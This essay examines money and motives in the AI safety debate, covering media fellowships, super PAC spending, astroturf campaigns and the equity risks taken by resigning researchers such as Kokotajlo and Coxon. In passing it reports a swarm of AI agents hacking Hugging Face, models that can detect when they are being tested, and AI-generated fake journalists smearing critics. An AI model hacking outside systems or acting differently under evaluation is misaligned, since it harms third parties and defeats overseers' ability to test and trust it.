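Suppose every grant were public. Readers could then discount what a grantee tells them, but the grantee would still need the next grant.

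Critics object to the funding of Tarbell, which pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms including Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Tarbell's backers as Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and accuses them of paying to insert reporters who amplify their fears. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is ruder and emphasizes Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. Tarbell answers that the journalists it funds are impartial.

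A list of donors and newsrooms doesn't show that anybody changed a story. Better evidence would come from comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk, or checking whether fellows report on the safety movement's failures as readily as on the companies'. The selection objection also applies here, since a donor who pays for more AI reporters will get more AI stories even if every reporter is scrupulous.

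Having one dominant donor makes this worse. A reporter on a Tarbell fellowship might quote a policy analyst and a university researcher, and readers would see three apparently independent people who agree. Coefficient could be partly funding all three, even if each has disclosed it somewhere. The coverage of this dispute has such connections too, since NBC News, which reported the subpoenas, hosts Tarbell fellows.

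Coefficient also regards the concentration as a problem, but for a different reason. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* summarises Coefficient's argument that relying on a few major philanthropists leaves the field fragile. Funding is becoming somewhat more diverse. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife and co-founder of their foundation, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of its giving across all causes.

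### The accusers' money

The movement's defenders often reply that the people who complain about its funding have plenty of money themselves. Their main example is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not give to candidates). Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim thought it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

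Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, provides the clearest example of astroturf, a paid campaign made to look like spontaneous public support. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in his newsletter, Obsolete, how marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. They approached Taylor Lorenz, who had called Yudkowsky and Soares grifters, but she wrote about the offer in Wired instead.

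Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. The super PAC Leading the Future said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One mocked "doomers", while the other pretended to be a violent doomer and posted a picture of an assault rifle. OpenAI denies funding or supporting either organisation and describes Brockman's donations as personal. Lovely doubts the denial because OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped set up Leading the Future.

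Lovely also answers the suggestion that Coxon's resignation thread was astroturf. He writes that no astroturf campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a fairly good argument. The industry has more money than the safety movement and still has a poor image, so money alone can't produce a reaction on that scale. Money could still have helped the thread start spreading, and a public relations firm is part of Coxon's story.

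After Coxon resigned, Johnston studied the backlash more systematically, using keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting it. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply just after the resignation. He found that the loudest accounts included those of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other industry-linked groups and the White House. He concluded that the accusation of a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

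The data support a weaker conclusion. Johnston chose accounts because they were pushing the backlash, so he can't say what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. One would also expect a sudden rise in hostile posts after the biggest AI story of the year if people were annoyed by it independently. Safety advocates' tweets that week would have been a useful comparison, and might have risen just as steeply. Johnston concedes that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He is also a party to the dispute, since he heads a watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

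Even if Leading the Future hires influencers, Coefficient's grants may still have distorted the debate. But the reply weakens Sacks's account, in which the money comes from only one side.

### Who spends more

How rich the safety movement looks depends on which industry money it is compared with. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $2.879 billion for the movement is nearly 29 times Leading the Future's $100 million, but less than 0.5% of the $600 billion or more that Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will spend on data centres and other AI infrastructure in the United States through 2028. Neither comparison is fair, because the $2.879 billion covers years of research grants, while Leading the Future is an election fund and Meta's spending is on buildings and chips.

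Election spending allows a like-for-like comparison, and the safety side had pulled ahead by October 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, by Hashim and Irwin's count, and had over $20 million left. The super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The super PAC's famous $100 million therefore seems, like Weiss-Blatt's total, to have included money that was only promised.

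The $48 million total includes many groups and private donors, while the $28.4 million belongs to one network. Hashim and Irwin also write for a publication that receives AI safety funding, and they claim some credit for the staff revolt. But Curi's figures support the same conclusion, and defenders of the movement can no longer describe it as the underfunded side in American elections.

Some new donors say the industry provoked them. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming the group's targets. But some of the safety side's own money isn't easy to trace. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by tech workers, raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a nonprofit that doesn't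 have to name its donors publicly.

Leading the Future's record also suggests that money doesn't necessarily settle AI policy. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but Hashim and Irwin point out that the man who beat him has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

### Money from inside the companies

The movement's next large donors will probably be people who got rich building AI. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours safety rules, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July. Anthropic also backs the PAC. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, predicts that "well over $100 billion" in pledged shares will become available for philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Anthropic founders' pledges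 are not legally binding.

Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the listings go ahead. That figure covers every cause, and AI safety would get only part of it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, finds it awkward that the budget for scrutinising AI companies would rise and fall with their share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI called in after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for software developers, in July. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, notes that Coefficient also helped Redwood get started.

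This is nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint that donors pay for too much alarm. Donors who hold Anthropic shares would have a reason to pay for alarm about every company except Anthropic, and a group that wanted a moratorium on advanced AI would be asking them to fund something that would make them poorer. Employees could reduce the conflict by selling their shares and putting the cash into a charitable fund before anyone applies for it, since a drop in Anthropic's value would then not shrink the fund. They might still be reluctant to fund attacks on their friends and former colleagues, and a published list of grants wouldn't show which applications they had rejected.

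## Researchers who gave up money to speak

Researchers at AI companies often get much of their pay in shares, so one who leaves to criticise the company may risk a fortune. Defenders of the safety movement treat such departures as some of their best evidence against the grift charge. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026. Both men took a real financial risk, but common accounts of what they lost are not quite accurate.

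### Kokotajlo and the exit papers

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's changing culture had begun to worry him before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then quickly rehired him. Three board members who focused on safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo said. He had resigned by late April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans).

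OpenAI expected departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Piper (2024) made the terms public on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The agreement lasted for life, and even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares or share-like rights they had already earned).

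He explained on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was replying to simeon_c, a commenter who wanted AI safety donors to compensate him. He found the equity hard to value but thought it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. Outside estimates go up to about $2 million, and if that was 85% of their wealth, they would have had about $350,000 left. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still applied, so refusing left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

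After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. The next day Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known it was there.

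Documents leaked to Vox made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. He had signed incorporation papers that let OpenAI take equity back. A letter signed by the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity, and at least two employees got only seven days to decide. When another refused to sign and sought a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that it could exclude him from future chances to sell it.

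Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Quartz that it would drop the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his vested equity.

He refused to sign when he had good reason to think that refusing would cost him $2 million, but he kept the money, so it is wrong to say that he gave it up. Piper's first article says that he "had to surrender" the equity, which is how he understood it at the time. Alexander's wording, that refusing "could have cost him" $2 million, is more accurate. There is some doubt about how much the equity was worth to a critic, because OpenAI did not say it would give up its power to keep critics out of share sales. When asked later, it only repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

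OpenAI later backed down, but that makes little difference to whether his refusal shows he was sincere, because he could hardly have counted on it when he refused.

The exit papers also count against the grift charge in general, because an OpenAI researcher in those years could make far more by keeping quiet than by working at a nonprofit that warned about AI. Most of the departing employees who resisted at first ended up signing. The equity provision dated from 2019, so for five years the silence of OpenAI's former staff was poor evidence that they were content.

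### How much a sacrifice should count

Economists and biologists call an act like Kokotajlo's a costly signal. It is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to give up the money. The strength of the evidence depends on the share of sincere people who would give it up and the share of insincere people who would.

Take a listener who thinks it equally likely that a departing researcher does or doesn't believe his own warnings. The researcher then refuses to sign away his right to criticise. All the numbers in this table are invented:

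| What refusing costs him | Sincere people who would refuse | Insincere people who would refuse | Chance that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand dollars | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Most of his wealth | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| Most of his wealth, but fame and a new post are likely | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Most of his wealth, but a donor will repay him | 80% | 60% | 57% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. In the second row, a refusal is twenty times as likely from a sincere person as from an insincere one, so the listener's odds go from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. In the third row, the ratio is only three to one. The researcher forfeits the same sum in both rows, but in the third he has rewards waiting for him, so the forfeit is weaker evidence that he is sincere.

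Kokotajlo had something to gain. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably rule someone out of leadership positions in AI safety, so refusing was good for his career among the people whose respect he may have wanted. He now runs a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and became well known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might overtake humans. But he belongs nearer the second row than the third, because the offer to raise money for him came after he refused, and a man planning to make a living from alarm would probably have known roughly what he wanted to say.

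simeon_c wanted to compensate Kokotajlo to reward him and to encourage future leavers to refuse as well. Others have suggested that donors match half of whatever a whistleblower loses. Such schemes would help sincere people who can't afford to speak, but would also make it cheaper for insincere people to imitate them, so the public would have less reason to be impressed by either group. Another proposal in the thread, to pay for a legal challenge to OpenAI's terms, would have freed people to speak without paying them for it.

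The table also leaves out people with other motives. A researcher who had fallen out with his managers might give up a lot of money for the freedom to attack them, whatever he thought about extinction. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he cared about something more than he cared about the money. We can only infer that it was the danger of AI from the rest of his career, including a forecast of AI's next five years that he published in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI.

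### Coxon's two months

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. He expected this to produce superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

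By the next day the announcement had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that he had given up his equity to leave. But in the interview he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that no equity vests until an employee has stayed six. So he had not yet earned any, and gave up the equity he would have begun to receive after another two months.

Alexander writes that Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars". That may be true if one counts everything he would have earned over several years, but everyone who resigns gives up future pay. It is more telling that someone interested only in money could have waited until November and posted the same thing. A cynic could reply that the midterm elections would have been over by then, and that a person who wanted the largest possible audience might have thought posting in September was worth the lost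 money.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is true, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if talk of extinction really did make AI companies more valuable. However, he had accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to promote its shares would be unlikely to do.

He didn't allege any secret misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared it would later come under pressure to skip steps. As an insider, he described his colleagues' beliefs and the models, which he said can detect when someone is testing them.

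Several of those colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A third, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

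Coxon had made a claim about what AI developers believe, and these researchers are in a position to know. But they work on safety, probably because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the company's engineers believe. They also risked little by posting, since their chief executive was giving similar warnings. An anonymous survey of the staff could check Marks's remark about seniority.

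### The believer and the publicist

Goertzel at first thought Coxon was a programmer whose own work had frightened him. He later decided that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry and chosen a strategic time to speak, with the support of an organised network.

Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Capital Research Center. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip at this point", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with the same funder, has for years advised idealistic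 young people to join AI companies and change them from within. Coxon also told Time that he hoped to do work similar to that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Goertzel takes this to mean that Coxon's aim is advocacy.

If all this is right, it mostly helps Coxon against the grift charge. A man who worried about AI before he had a job in it, and who still worried after three years of industry pay, probably means what he says. The scholarship was also small compared with what an OpenAI researcher can earn. But Goertzel's account weakens the impression many readers must have had, that Coxon was a neutral engineer who changed his mind after seeing the work from inside. Someone who arrived expecting disaster might have found signs of it in almost anything he saw, so his alarm is weaker evidence than a convert's would be. It is also a little odd that he spent years in pretraining, which makes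 models more capable. Either the advice to work from within or the pay could explain that.

Pirate Wires, the publication hostile to effective altruism, made a more damaging accusation in a post on X on 24 September. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisations, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source said that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

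Anonymous sources speaking to a hostile outlet are not strong evidence, but the accusation is specific. If DEY. took on Coxon only after his posts had spread, his denial could have been true when he made it. The detail about Soares is harder to explain that way, because it suggests the firm knew what was coming. There was certainly some planning, since ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* notes that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive on the resignation the same day, so Coxon must have talked to a reporter beforehand.

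Hiring a publicist is what one would expect from someone who thinks everyone may die and wants to warn them, so it has almost no bearing on whether Coxon believes the warning. Lying about the publicist would matter, because most readers have to take his word for what he saw at two secretive companies. Who paid the publicist's firm would also matter. If a donor-funded group did, the episode would be a good example of money influencing which warnings the public hears.

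Garrison Lovely doubts that any astroturf campaign could produce such a response. In Obsolete, he suggests that timing explains it, because Coxon's message was old news to insiders but arrived after weeks of coverage of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Lichtenberg makes a similar case using earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made nearly the same complaint as Coxon's and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views in two days. Public opinion turned against data centres around the time Sharma left, and by September Coxon had a much angrier audience.

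The safety movement had rich donors in both 2024 and February 2026, so their existence can't explain why only Coxon's post spread so widely. A publicist may still have helped it spread. Lichtenberg also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 115 million views don't make him any more credible than Sharma.

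### What a few resignations can't show

People tell these stories because the sums were large, so the researchers in them are a poor sample of the people who work on AI safety. Alexander says there are dozens of similar cases, but many more worried researchers have stayed in well-paid jobs. In July, at least 1,100 AI company employees and executives signed a letter asking for a way to slow development, and they did not have to resign to sign it.

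Researchers' salaries are also weak evidence that they are insincere. In the second row of the table, 80% of sincere people would keep the money, as would 99% of insincere ones, so learning that a researcher kept it should lower a listener's estimate of his sincerity only from 50% to about 45%. Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best, and a person who believes that has an honest reason to stay there. A person who simply likes the pay also has a reason to stay, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. Some nonprofit researchers make a less visible sacrifice by turning down industry jobs, but others never had such an offer.

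Sincere people can also have little to report. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer allows that confidentiality agreements may have kept the group from saying more. That is a good excuse, but outsiders still had very little to check.

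They can also be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport accepts that Hubinger and Marks are entirely sincere, and he is furious with them. He doesn't think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real hazard is agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He argues that the companies could stop building those with almost no loss of revenue. He suspects that they carry on because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence, so he sees their sincerity as part of the problem.

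Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* described AI agents surpassing humans at everything around the end of 2027, but in November 2025 he said his median date for AGI was in the 2030s. He was presumably sincere both times, and the equity he risked in 2024 is no reason to prefer one date to the other.
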